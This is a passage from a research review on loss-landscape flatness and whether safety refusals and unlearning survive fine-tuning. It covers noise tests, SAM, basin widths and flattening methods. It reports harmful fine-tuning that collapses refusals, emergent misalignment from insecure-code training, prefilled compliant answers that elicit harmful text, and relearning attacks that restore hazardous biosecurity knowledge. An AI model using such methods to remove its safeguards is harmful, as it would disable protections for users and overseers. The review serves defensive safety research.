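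The score also depends heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. Removing it from Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 cut the score from 74.11 to 20.78. With their default prompts, Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 scored higher than Vicuna (82.04 against 77.37), but Vicuna scored higher when both used LLaMA2's prompt (81.62 against 73.69). Anyone who downloads a model can change its prompt, so it is unclear which score a developer should use as a forecast.

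### Basins for other abilities

Chen and colleagues extended the test to general knowledge, mathematics and coding as well as safety. They added independent Gaussian noise of the same scale to every weight in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-8B-2410.

Each ability had its own basin. In Qwen2.5-7B, the mathematics score stayed at 0.84 until the noise exceeded 0.0015 per weight. The coding score fell from 0.88 to 0.80 at a noise of 0.003, to 0.45 at 0.005 and to zero at 0.006. In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was about as wide as the general-knowledge basin, and the coding basin was narrower. In Mistral, the safety basin was much narrower than the general-knowledge basin. Chen and colleagues inferred that Llama and Qwen would tend to lose coding ability first, and that Mistral might lose its safety more easily when fine-tuned.

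They do not explain why Mistral differs, beyond noting that the size of these basins depends on the model and its training settings. Less thorough safety training is a plausible cause, and so is the system prompt, given how much the older Mistral model relied on it. The three models differ in too many ways for the noise test to separate these explanations.

The wide safety basins in Llama and Qwen are ambiguous too. Enough noise stops a model from writing any sensible text, including refusals. If safety and general knowledge fail at the same distance, the basin's edge may only mark the point where the model breaks down. Automatic scoring makes this harder to detect. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a small Qwen model fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions until it answered safety questions with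 single characters. An automated judge marked many of those answers as unsafe. Peng and colleagues report that their noisy models still wrote fluently when the harmful response rate was high, so a general breakdown does not explain every basin edge.

Comparing abilities raises a similar problem, because some tests are harder than others. Chen and colleagues found that easier tests tended to have wider basins. A coding answer passes only if the whole program is correct, while a refusal can be worded in many ways. Coding could therefore look more fragile only because its test allows fewer mistakes.

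Both groups found wider basins in larger models. Chen and colleagues saw barely any basin in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights, and the 32-billion-weight version's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion version's. The noise per weight was the same for each model, so the difference isn't merely the result of spreading a fixed amount of noise over more weights.

### Why the basins have flat floors

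The basins appear when a test marks each answer right or wrong. When Chen and colleagues scored the same model by the probability it assigned to the correct answers, the landscape was smooth, with no flat floor or sudden edge.

The difference comes partly from how a model chooses tokens. Suppose it always picks the most likely one, and noise lowers the probability of the correct token from 0.9 to 0.6. The model still picks that token, so its score does not change, but the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51. If the probability falls further to 0.45 and a wrong token reaches 0.5, the model gives a wrong answer. A flat score can therefore hide a steady fall in the probability of the correct token, and it does not show how much more noise would cause an error.

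Chen and colleagues argue that this does not fully explain the basins. Noisy copies of Qwen2.5-7B all refused a hacking request, but in different words. The models always chose the most likely token, so the noise had changed the wording without changing the decision to refuse. This is evidence of some redundancy in how the model refuses, but the test still converts a gradual change into a yes-or-no result.

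The choice of score also explains why the two groups disagree. Peng and colleagues found that general abilities declined gradually under noise and concluded that the basin shape was unique to safety. Chen and colleagues attribute the gradual decline to the earlier study's use of likelihood to score general abilities. That study scored safety by the presence of refusal phrases, so the contrast between the two landscapes may not reflect a difference between safety and other abilities.

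### Random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions

Noise tests reveal little about fine-tuning unless fine-tuning behaves like noise. Chen and colleagues examined this by comparing random directions with a worst-case direction and a fine-tuning direction, all scaled to the same length. To get the worst-case direction, they repeatedly adjusted a change in the weights to raise the loss as much as possible. The fine-tuning direction was the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning.

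Moving the weights along the worst-case direction made every ability in all three models collapse, even at the smallest step tested. Every model has such a direction, so this test could not show whether one model was more robust than another, or whether safety was more robust than coding.

The fine-tuning directions gave more varied results. Chen and colleagues tested three of them, all in Qwen2.5-7B:

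- Toward Qwen2.5-7B-1M, an official version of the same model with further training, the landscape resembled the one for random noise, and safety survived across a similar range.
- Toward a version fine-tuned on the ordinary instructions in Alpaca, the basins were narrower and sharper.
- Toward a version fine-tuned for ten steps on harmful AdvBench examples, safety collapsed quickly, while mathematics, coding and general knowledge stayed intact.

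The starting model was the same each time, so its random-noise basin was too. The width of that basin cannot account for the different outcomes, which depended on the training data. (The third result is somewhat exaggerated as a measure of general safety, because AdvBench also supplied the safety test.)

Random noise can miss such a dangerous direction because it is spread over so many directions. Chen and colleagues put the radius of Qwen's basin at about 250, which is the total length of noise of 0.003 per weight. But along any one direction chosen in advance, that noise typically moves the model by only 0.003. The ten training steps on harmful data moved it 0.071 along the direction that mattered, about 24 times as far.

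Testing more random directions does not solve this. Chen and colleagues showed with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions left Qwen's safety score unchanged at one noise level. But the direction of fine-tuning is not random, and it can consistently be one that random sampling would almost never find. When Peng and colleagues tried to plot the path of fine-tuning, they found that random directions were nearly perpendicular to it and did not capture it, so they used the line from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones. Along that line, each pass through the harmful data moved the model closer to the edge of the basin and finally out of it. When they mixed 100 safe examples with the 100 harmful ones, the model stayed in the basin.

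The distances between released models also show that the safety region cannot be a ball. Qwen2.5-7B's base model, which lacks the later chat and safety training, is only 26 from the chat model. If every point within 250 of the chat model were safe, the base model would have to be about as safe as the chat model.

### A region that is wide in one direction and narrow in another

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this unevenness directly in *AsFT*. They defined the alignment direction as the difference between a chat model's weights and those of its base model. They then recorded how far the weights could move in that direction, and in the direction of harmful fine-tuning, while the model stayed safe. They called the result a "narrow safety basin".

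Tolerance along the alignment direction was 13 times as large as along the harmful direction in Llama-2, 44 times in Qwen-2 and 67 times in Gemma-2. A single average width would hide these differences, as equal traces hid the difference between behaviors A and B in the earlier example.

In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the same models to classify news articles, using 1,000 training examples, a tenth of them harmful. They did not use the tolerances to predict the outcome, but comparing the two sets of results gives a small test of whether they could have.

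| Model | Tolerance along alignment direction | Tolerance along harmful direction | Harmful responses after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 17.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 32.0% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 49.2% |

Qwen-2 had the highest tolerance in both directions and ended up the most harmful. Along the alignment direction, the ranking is the exact reverse of what width would predict. Three models are too few to establish a reversed relationship, and fine-tuning may have moved some of them farther than others. Still, the result conflicts with the agreement Peng and colleagues found in two models.

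Yang and colleagues also used the alignment direction to protect models. They penalized the part of each update perpendicular to it, which reduced Llama-2's harmful responses from 17.6% to 4.0% without lowering its accuracy on the news task. Penalizing the part along that direction did not help. These results fit their picture of a narrow basin. But nearly all of an ordinary update is perpendicular to any single direction, so the first penalty may also have worked by keeping the weights closer to where they started.

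### Does safety have directions of its own?

Safety would be easiest to protect in this way if it depended on directions that other abilities do not need. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. NeurIPS 2025 lists the paper under an earlier title, *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*.

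They found the directions in which the weights changed most between each base model and its aligned version. Then they fine-tuned the aligned models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay in those directions. Both kinds of update had about the same share of their squared length there. If the directions were specific to safety, the harmful updates should have had a larger share than the mathematical ones.

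Keeping the alignment directions still preserved more of the gain in mathematics, and more of the increase in harmfulness, than keeping the same number of random directions, but the difference was often small. In Llama-3.2-1B, for example, harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 was 3.66 with three quarters of the alignment directions kept and about 3.55 with the same number of random ones.

Ponkshe and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of mathematics problems and harmful examples, then tried to remove the harmfulness by deleting the alignment directions from the update. Mathematical ability fell along with harmfulness. The main directions of the harmful update overlapped more with those of the mathematics update than with those of the alignment change.

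These results are compatible with Guo and colleagues' finding that much of the curvature for refusals lies in a few directions, because a direction can be steep for refusals and also matter for mathematics. Shared directions would help explain why harmless fine-tuning damages safety, since learning mathematics could require changes in directions that refusals depend on. However, Ponkshe and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, because they searched for these directions in the weight changes rather than in the curvature of a behavior loss for refusals.

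In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that safety occupies a distinct region that fine-tuning leaves largely undisturbed. They compared six models' losses on individual examples before and after fine-tuning. On harmful content, the correlation was above 0.99 for the Llama and Qwen models, 0.80 for Gemma 2 and 0.77 for a Mistral model. On ordinary instructions, it was much lower, and close to zero for several models. They also plotted the loss of Llama-3-8B on a grid of small weight changes. By their measure of curvature, fine-tuning altered the landscape by 1.5% for harmful content and 20.4% for general instructions.

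But fine-tuning on Dolly, a dataset of ordinary instructions, made the models much less safe. The rate of harmful responses rose from 1.4% to 25.5% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0% to 24.7% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 0% to 21.4% in Llama-2-7B. The preserved shape of the landscape does not mean that refusals persist, because its height can change while its shape stays the same. If fine-tuning lowered the loss on every harmful example by the same amount, the correlation would be exactly 1, even though each example would have become more likely.

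This may mean that refusals are easier to recover. Bach and colleagues used the curvature of the loss on ordinary examples to find updates that made harmful text less likely with little loss of other abilities. The updates reduced Llama-3.1-8B's harmful responses from 25.5% to 3.0%, which fits the earlier evidence that fine-tuning can outweigh refusals without erasing them. But the recovery was incomplete. When they supplied the first few words of a compliant answer, the repaired model continued with harmful text 63.0% of the time, compared with 47.4% for the original.

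The two groups disagree partly because they measured different things. Ponkshe and colleagues asked which weight changes affect safety, while Bach and colleagues asked whether the pattern of losses on harmful text stays the same. That pattern could survive even if safety and mathematics depend on the same weights.

### Does basin width forecast what fine-tuning removes?

The evidence across models is thin and inconsistent. Peng and colleagues compared two models, which differed by a few percentage points in the predicted order. The three models Yang and colleagues measured did not follow the expected order. Neither group showed that a noise test predicts better than the harmful response rate before fine-tuning, which is much easier to measure.

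Chen and colleagues made the clearest prediction, that Mistral would lose safety more easily than Llama or Qwen, but they did not fine-tune Mistral to check it. Peng and colleagues gave a Mistral model a VISAGE score but did not fine-tune it either. The correlations from Bach and colleagues come closest to a test, since losses on harmful content changed most in Mistral. However, they used a different Mistral model and did not report how often it gave harmful responses after fine-tuning. Gemma's correlation was also almost as low as Mistral's.

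The comparison between abilities is based mainly on Qwen2.5-7B, and in one case it predicted the wrong result for that model. Coding had a narrower basin than safety, but fine-tuning on harmful examples destroyed safety and left coding intact. Chen and colleagues intended their prediction only for benign fine-tuning, but a developer who releases a model's weights cannot count on others to fine-tune it only on benign data.

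A better test would compare models that are equally safe now but differ in basin depth. Bach and colleagues produced a pair that comes close. Two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, protected by different methods, gave harmful responses to 1.5% and 3.4% of requests, but their VISAGE scores were 56.1 and 32.1. Fine-tuning both on the same new data would show whether the deeper basin gives any extra protection.

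Directional measurements may be more useful if a developer knows what kind of data later users are likely to train on. Chen and colleagues used them to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They computed gradients for Qwen2.5-7B on insecure and secure code and moved the weights along each. The safety basin was much narrower along the insecure direction, while the basins for general knowledge were similar in both directions. The gradients can be computed before fine-tuning starts, so the method could be used to forecast its effects. But the researchers already knew which dataset causes misalignment, and they tested only one model. The method also assumes that fine-tuning keeps moving the weights in roughly the initial direction, which Springer and colleagues dispute.

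## Experiments that flatten a model before fine-tuning

Changing a model's flatness before fine-tuning can test whether flatness itself reduces forgetting. Experiments so far have measured how well models retain capabilities such as predicting web text or answering science questions. None has tested whether refusals or other safety behaviors survive.

### Longer pretraining can make a model more fragile

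More pretraining can improve a model and still leave it worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues found this in OLMo-1B, an open language model with published checkpoints from throughout its pretraining. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations, and kept the learning rate that gave the best instruction following.

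Jacob Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning, which they call catastrophic overtraining. Before fine-tuning, their model with about 1 billion weights kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about 2% lower on science questions. Its performance was roughly the same as that of a model pretrained on half as much text. They did not see this effect in models with 7 billion weights after up to 3 trillion tokens. Those models had seen only about 430 tokens per weight, compared with about 3,000 for the smaller model, so the effect might still appear with much longer training.

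Later checkpoints from a single run have had more training, but they also have a lower learning rate. To remove the difference in learning rate, Jacob Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. They then added Gaussian noise to the weights, scaled to the spread of the initial random weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with more pretraining, as did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate on mathematics, code or question answering.

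Overtraining sets in when the model's sensitivity to fine-tuning grows faster than the base model improves. Suppose extra pretraining lowers the base model's loss from 3.5 to 3.4, but fine-tuning then adds 0.3 to the loss instead of 0.1. The loss after fine-tuning rises from 3.6 to 3.7. A higher fine-tuning learning rate makes overtraining set in earlier in pretraining. A lower one delays it but may keep the model from learning the new task well.

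A sharper landscape would make a model more sensitive to noise. But pretraining for longer also changes many other things about the model, so this experiment alone can't show that sharpness causes forgetting.

### Pretraining for flatness

Watts, Springer and colleagues tried to prevent the growth in sensitivity. In more than 80 runs, they pretrained models with 20, 60 and 150 million weights on 4 to 192 billion tokens of web text. They compared the standard recipe, which used AdamW, with SAM, higher peak learning rates, and shorter annealing (the last stretch of training, when the learning rate falls). They then did 3,500 fine-tuning runs on code, mathematics, instructions and music.

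A model may forget less only because it learned less during fine-tuning. To account for this, Watts and colleagues fine-tuned every model at many learning rates and compared the least forgetting at each level of fine-tuning loss. Their clearest result came from models with 60 million weights, pretrained on 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned on StarCoder, a dataset of computer code. At the same fine-tuning loss, the loss on web text rose by 0.5 in the AdamW model and by 0.1 in the SAM model. SAM's benefit was smallest on Tülu-3, an instruction dataset that probably resembles the pretraining text more closely.

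SAM's advantage grew with the length of pretraining. AdamW models became steadily more fragile, as Jacob Springer's team had found, while SAM models largely avoided this. SAM models also forgot less than AdamW models with the same pretraining loss, which suggests that SAM doesn't help merely by slowing learning, as stopping early would. The comparison favors SAM because it used more computation, but spending the same computation on more AdamW training would probably not have matched SAM's results, since longer AdamW training made forgetting worse.

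The learning rate had a similar effect. In the same 60-million-weight model, a peak rate of 0.0003 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but the highest rate tried, 0.003, gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting. Annealing over the last 20% of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, but annealing over the last 5% led to less forgetting. Developers usually choose these settings by pretraining loss alone, so they will tend to pick a model that forgets more when fine-tuned.

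Using SAM only during annealing, the last 10% of training, kept much of its benefit and added about 10% to the computation, which made it practical to test on a larger model.

### Results with a billion weights

Watts and colleagues took a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on 50 billion more, once with AdamW and once with SAM. The two versions had nearly the same average score on ten standard tests, 43.2 for AdamW and 42.9 for SAM. Fine-tuning both to a matched loss lowered the SAM version's average score by less than the AdamW version's. The drop was 31% smaller with MetaMath and 22% smaller with StackMathQA, both mathematics datasets, and 35% smaller with Tülu-3.

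Watts and colleagues are inconsistent about the fourth dataset, MusicPile. They write in their results that SAM was more robust on all four datasets, but they write in their conclusion that it did not reduce forgetting on MusicPile. None of their tables gives the scores.

The other results come from one training run per optimizer, so it is unclear how much they would vary between runs. The average score is also an imperfect measure of forgetting for MetaMath. That dataset draws partly on the training problems of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions that is also one of the ten tests. Fine-tuning on MetaMath could therefore raise part of the average score even if the model has forgotten other skills.

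Watts and colleagues also compressed both models by quantization, storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. They report that SAM reduced the resulting loss of performance by 40%, but most of that reduction came from one test, GSM8K.

| Test score | AdamW, full precision | AdamW, 4-bit | SAM, full precision | SAM, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 44.0 | 21.6 | 42.5 | 35.2 |
| Average of the other nine tests | 43.1 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 41.2 |
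| Average of all ten | 43.2 | 38.9 | 42.9 | 40.6 |

Without GSM8K, the same calculation gives a reduction of about 17%. SAM still helped, but less broadly than a reader would assume from the headline figure. The paper doesn't give this breakdown for the fine-tuning results, so it is unclear whether they also depend on one test.

### Did lower curvature cause the improvement?

With small batches, SAM may lower only average sharpness, which does not necessarily flatten a model in the directions that matter for forgetting. Because SAM minimizes the highest loss nearby, it can also select a sharp minimum with a low loss over a flatter one with a higher loss. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe this second problem in *C-Flat++*, which studies image models that learn a series of tasks, and add a penalty on the steepest nearby slope to counter it.

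Watts and colleagues measured directional sharpness in their 60-million-parameter models along the updates that fine-tuning on StarCoder made. Sharpness rose with the length of pretraining, but it was lower and rose more slowly in the SAM models. Higher peak learning rates also lowered it.

They then compared the quadratic formula's predictions of forgetting with the observed damage. The formula usually overestimated the damage. It was fairly accurate after short pretraining and small fine-tuning steps, but became less accurate with more pretraining and with larger steps. It also fit SAM models better than AdamW models.

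Large steps probably break the formula's assumption of constant curvature. The effect of pretraining length is more of a problem for forecasting, because developers now train small models for a very long time. Llama-3-8B, for example, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per weight. The longest runs of the 60-million-weight model, where the formula was loosest, used 3,200 tokens per weight. The formula may still be useful as a rough ceiling on the damage to such models, but not as an estimate.

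Watts and colleagues conclude that SAM models forget less because they are flatter, not because fine-tuning moves them a shorter distance. Their evidence is stronger for the role of flatness than for ruling out distance, since they show that directional sharpness fell but do not report how far the models moved. Lowering a loose upper bound on forgetting also need not reduce actual forgetting by the same proportion. The strongest reason to credit flatness is that SAM and higher learning rates work quite differently, yet both reduced directional sharpness and forgetting.

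### Pretraining with random noise

Chen and colleagues used a more direct method to flatten a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights. For each training example, they added fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01 to every weight, computed the gradient at the noisy weights, and used it to update the original weights. In effect, this adds a penalty on average sharpness to the ordinary loss.

After 300,000 steps, they fine-tuned this model and an ordinary one on Alpaca.

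| | AdamW | Noise training |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on pretraining text before fine-tuning | 2.94 | 2.97 |
| Loss on pretraining text after fine-tuning | 3.49 | 3.37 |
| Increase | 0.55 | 0.40 |

The model trained with noise started slightly worse than the ordinary model but forgot 27% less and ended better. It learned the new instructions almost as fast. The benefit was less clear on six standard tests, where the noise-trained model scored higher on three and lower on three after fine-tuning.

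Chen and colleagues make the stronger claim that there is a "strict correspondence" between resistance to noise and resistance to fine-tuning, based on a second set of models trained for 40,000 steps. Their own figures don't support this. The next table gives the rise in loss after adding noise of 0.02 to each weight, and after fine-tuning on C4, another collection of web text. The C4 column compares the models after each had moved the same distance, equivalent to changing each weight by 0.0001. Continuous dropout is an older technique that adds randomness during training.

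| Pretraining method | Rise in loss from noise | Rise in loss from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.63 | 1.85 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 0.41 | 2.23 |
| SAM, ρ = 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Continuous dropout, 0.1 | 0.19 | 3.67 |
| Continuous dropout, 0.4 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Noise training | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is only about 0.26. Continuous dropout at 0.1 made the model much more resistant to noise than AdamW did, but nearly doubled the damage from fine-tuning. It also did worse than AdamW at all the other distances tested on C4 and at all distances on a dataset of code. SAM with a large radius led to the least forgetting at the distance in the table, but noise training led to the least when fine-tuning moved the weights more than about twice as far.

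Some ways of flattening a model greatly reduce forgetting. But a model can withstand random noise and still forget during fine-tuning, so a developer who compares training methods by adding noise could choose the worst one.

### Flattening a robot model during fine-tuning

Applying SAM only during fine-tuning can also help. Zhang and Bisk (2026), in *Flatness Preserves Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Fine-tuning such a model on a small set of demonstrations often teaches it to ignore the instruction. If every demonstration in a scene shows the robot picking up the cream cheese, the model may pick up the cream cheese even when instructed to pick up the butter.

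Zhang and Bisk fine-tuned the model π0.5 on 40 simulated tasks, then gave it new instructions in familiar scenes from three sets of tests. They measured sharpness as the largest rise in the fine-tuning loss within a fixed distance, adjusted for the loss.

| Fine-tuning method | Sharpness | LIBERO-PRO | LangGap | LIBERO-CF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.032 | 29.7% | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| Low learning rate | 0.022 | 35.6% | 33.2% | 48.5% |
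| Low learning rate and weight decay | 0.021 | 37.7% | 34.4% | 48.7% |
| Low learning rate and weight averaging | 0.015 | 34.6% | 35.1% | 46.4% |
| Low learning rate and SAM | 0.010 | 42.2% | 35.5% | 51.4% |
| Low learning rate, SAM and weight averaging | 0.012 | 43.6% | 38.2% | 53.3% |

Flatter models generally followed new instructions better. Sharpness and success had rank correlations of −0.77, −0.94 and −0.77 on the three tests. Weight averaging was an exception, because it made the model flatter than weight decay did but gave worse results on two of the tests.

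The paper's headline gains are larger than the effect of SAM alone. Zhang and Bisk report an improvement of 16 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning on LIBERO-PRO, but that figure also includes the effect of the lower learning rate. Compared with a model trained at the same low rate, SAM added 6.6 points on LIBERO-PRO, 2.3 on LangGap and 2.9 on LIBERO-CF. On a real robot, SAM raised the average success rate on five tasks from 13.8% to 36.3%.

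Like the optimizer comparison by O'Neill and colleagues, these results concern the flatness of the new task's loss after fine-tuning. They suggest a way to reduce the damage from fine-tuning, but not to predict that damage before release.

### Does longer training widen or narrow the basin?

Chen and colleagues plotted the loss landscape of their GPT-2 model at successive stages of pretraining and found that its basin gradually widened. So they suggest that training for longer than usual could make a model more robust to fine-tuning. Jacob Springer's team and Watts's team both concluded the opposite, but the experiments differ in several ways.

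| | Chen and colleagues | Jacob Springer and colleagues | Watts and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the main model | 127 million | 30 million | 60 million |
| Tokens per weight | Up to about 160 | About 130 to 4,300 | 200 to 3,200 |
| Noise added | Equal for every weight | Scaled to the initial weights | Scaled to each layer's current weights |
| Result compared over training | Width of the basin | Rise in perplexity | Loss after adding noise |

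The GPT-2 run ended at about the training length where the other experiments began, so its basin might have narrowed if training had continued.

The measures also differ, so a basin can widen while a model becomes more sensitive to noise. Suppose an early model has a loss of 3.8, and noise of size s raises it by s². A later model has a loss of 3.0, and the same noise raises it by 3s². If the basin ends where the loss reaches 4, its width grows from 0.45 to 0.58. But noise of size 0.3 now raises the loss by 0.27 instead of 0.09. Tests that score answers as right or wrong can also hide growing sensitivity.

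The amount of noise also affects what a test measures. In their other tests on GPT-2, Chen and colleagues added noise of up to 0.035 per weight, which is more than the typical size of GPT-2's weights at the start of training (about 0.02). This range shows how far a model can move before it breaks down. Watts and colleagues changed each layer by at most 2.5% of its size, which shows how quickly a model starts to get worse.

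The learning rate may explain more of the disagreement than any of these. Rofin and colleagues measured how much the predictions of five language models changed under noise at different points in pretraining. Two of the models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3-3B, had trained at a constant learning rate for a long time before annealing. Their sensitivity to noise stayed about the same during the constant phase, even as they trained on more tokens, and rose sharply once the rate began to fall. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues conclude that annealing is a bigger cause of overtraining than the number of tokens, but they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

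Annealing can't fully explain why longer pretraining makes models more fragile, because Jacob Springer's team lowered the learning rate to zero in every controlled run and the longer runs were still more fragile. But a longer run with a gradual schedule also spends more steps at low learning rates, which gives the model more time to sharpen. The experiments by Watts and colleagues don't separate the effects of training length and learning rate either. They found that a lower peak learning rate makes forgetting worse, but they chose the peak rate for each training length by pretraining loss. For the 60-million-weight model, it fell from 0.001 at 12 billion tokens to 0.0003 at 192 billion.

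A cleaner test would be to train one model at a constant learning rate, branch off at several points, and anneal every branch over the same number of steps. If the later branches forgot no more than the earlier ones, long training would be harmless by itself.

### Flatness or distance moved?

Distance is easier to measure than flatness, and it has a larger exponent in the quadratic formula. Distance could also explain why fine-tuning with a low learning rate protects a model. *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* (2025) reports that smaller learning rates greatly reduced the loss of general abilities, with comparable performance on the new task. Rofin and colleagues found the same in their four models when they compared runs with equal fine-tuning loss. Higher rates also changed the models' internal features more.

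Rofin and colleagues argue that distance does not trivially explain their result, because all the runs they compared had reached the same loss. But two runs can reach the same loss at very different distances from their starting weights. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on Alpaca, roughly tripling the learning rate, from 0.000003 to 0.00001, increased the distance more than twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3.14. Without the distances for Rofin and colleagues' runs, it is hard to say how much of the benefit of a low learning rate comes from moving the weights less.

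Distance from the original model is a poor predictor of whether safety survives when updates go in different directions. The official long-context version of Qwen2.5-7B is a distance of 152 from the original chat model, yet it lies within the region where Chen and colleagues found that safety survives. The ten harmful training steps that made safety collapse moved the model less than 1/2,000 of that distance.

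Evolution strategies provide another counterexample. These methods try many random changes to the weights and move toward the ones that score best, without computing gradients. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares them with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that uses gradients. Evolution strategies moved the weights farther, but in the easier of two settings, they raised all three models' average scores on five tasks outside the training data, while GRPO lowered them. The score was the share of problems solved in at least one of 32 attempts. One plausible reason is that updates built from random changes spread over many directions, most of them flat. An earlier study found severe forgetting with evolution strategies, but it tested only one model on one task outside the training data.

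*The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* (2026) describes the same problem as a "drift paradox," in which two models can move roughly the same distance but differ greatly in how well they keep their general abilities. It attributes this to trajectory lock-in, meaning that during fine-tuning on a narrow task under fixed conditions, task loss and general performance follow one shared curve. Many methods meant to stabilize fine-tuning only slow the model's progress along that curve, so at any given step it has forgotten less only because it has learned less.

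Preserving more general ability at the same training performance requires updates in different directions, along which the loss has less curvature. Such updates had this effect in the experiments on lock-in, which fits the quadratic formula. Comparing models at equal fine-tuning loss is important because a method that merely slows training looks protective after the same number of steps, even though it has no advantage once the models have learned equally well.

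Curvature may also affect how long newly learned behaviors last. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* examines this by fine-tuning Pythia-70M, a small language model, and then training it on ordinary pretraining text again. At each step of this later training, the study splits the change in the fine-tuning loss into a part due to slope and a part due to curvature. The curvature part mattered more when the fine-tuning data had contained less ordinary text. Safety training often uses narrow data too, so mixing in ordinary text could make its effects last longer, though this experiment did not test refusals.

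## Experiments that flatten safety training and unlearning

Researchers have also used flattening to make safety training harder to undo with later training. Some experiments focus on refusals and others on unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge or habits from a finished model. The experiments flatten three different losses, so they do not all test the same idea.

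### Three losses to flatten

Unlearning minimizes a forget loss, which is low when the model does badly on material it should forget, and an ordinary loss on material it should keep. Retraining on the forgotten material raises the forget loss again. If the forget loss is flat, the same change in the weights should restore less of that material.

To make refusals persist, a developer can flatten the harmful loss, which is the ordinary loss on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. This loss is high in a model that refuses, and harmful fine-tuning lowers it. When it is flat, no small change in the weights lowers it much.

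Another option is to flatten the loss on the data a later user trains on. Only the user, or a company that fine-tunes models for the user, can do this. The case for it is less direct because the user's data usually contain no refusals. Guo and colleagues expect it to help by steering fine-tuning away from sharp regions, where small updates could disturb refusals.

Flattening the forget loss can amount to the same thing as flattening the harmful loss. Suppose the forget loss is −L, where L is the ordinary loss on the unwanted text. The most that a move of length ρ can raise the forget loss is then

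L(w) − min over ‖e‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + e) ≈ ρ‖g‖ − (ρ²/2)·κ

which is also the most that such a move can lower L. Here g is the gradient of L, and κ is its curvature along g. For small ρ the slope matters most, and positive curvature makes the result smaller. A model can therefore count as flat in this sense even if its Hessian is large. The quadratic forgetting formula covers a different situation, in which the slope is zero and only curvature matters.

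A small slope slows harmful fine-tuning because each step is shorter and the loss falls less over the same distance. With plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01, a slope of 10 moves the weights by 0.1 and lowers the harmful loss by about 1. A slope of 1 moves them by 0.01 and lowers the loss by about 0.01. Adam weakens this effect because it rescales the step for each weight, so small gradients can still produce sizable steps.

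Ordinary safety training can make the loss on refusals very flat, but it tends to leave the loss on harmful responses steep. If a token has probability p, the slope of its loss with respect to its logit is −(1 − p). The slope therefore has a size of 0.01 for a refusal word with probability 0.99, and 0.99 for a compliant word with probability 0.01.

### Unlearning hazardous knowledge with SAM

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, applied SAM to the forget loss and used ordinary gradients for the material to be kept. SAM's temporary uphill step, of length ρ, imitates an attempt to restore the lost knowledge.

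The main test used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open chat model, and the biosecurity questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The basic unlearning method was negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats the unwanted text as examples of bad answers. The test compared NPO alone with NPO combined with SAM or one of four other ways of smoothing the loss. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly; guessing would score about 25%. The stronger retraining test used more data than the mild one, and the longer test repeated the mild test's data.

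| Unlearning method | Before retraining | After mild retraining | After stronger retraining | After longer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO alone | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% |
| With SAM | 26% | 30% | 55% | 41% |
| With random weight noise | 26% | 35% | 59% | 58% |
| With a curvature penalty | 25% | 38% | 57% | 48% |
| With a gradient penalty | 27% | 39% | 57% | 57% |
| With weight averaging | 26% | 31% | 60% | 57% |

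SAM gave the most protection in all three tests but lowered the MMLU score by about two points. With NPO alone, the model returned almost to its original accuracy in the two harder tests. SAM more than halved the recovery in the longer test, but the model still regained most of the lost knowledge in the stronger one.

Adding random noise is the most direct way to lower average sharpness, but it gave little protection in the longer test. SAM guards against weight changes in the direction that raises the forget loss fastest, which is closer to the direction in which retraining moves the weights. These results fit the earlier evidence that fine-tuning does not change the weights the way random noise does.

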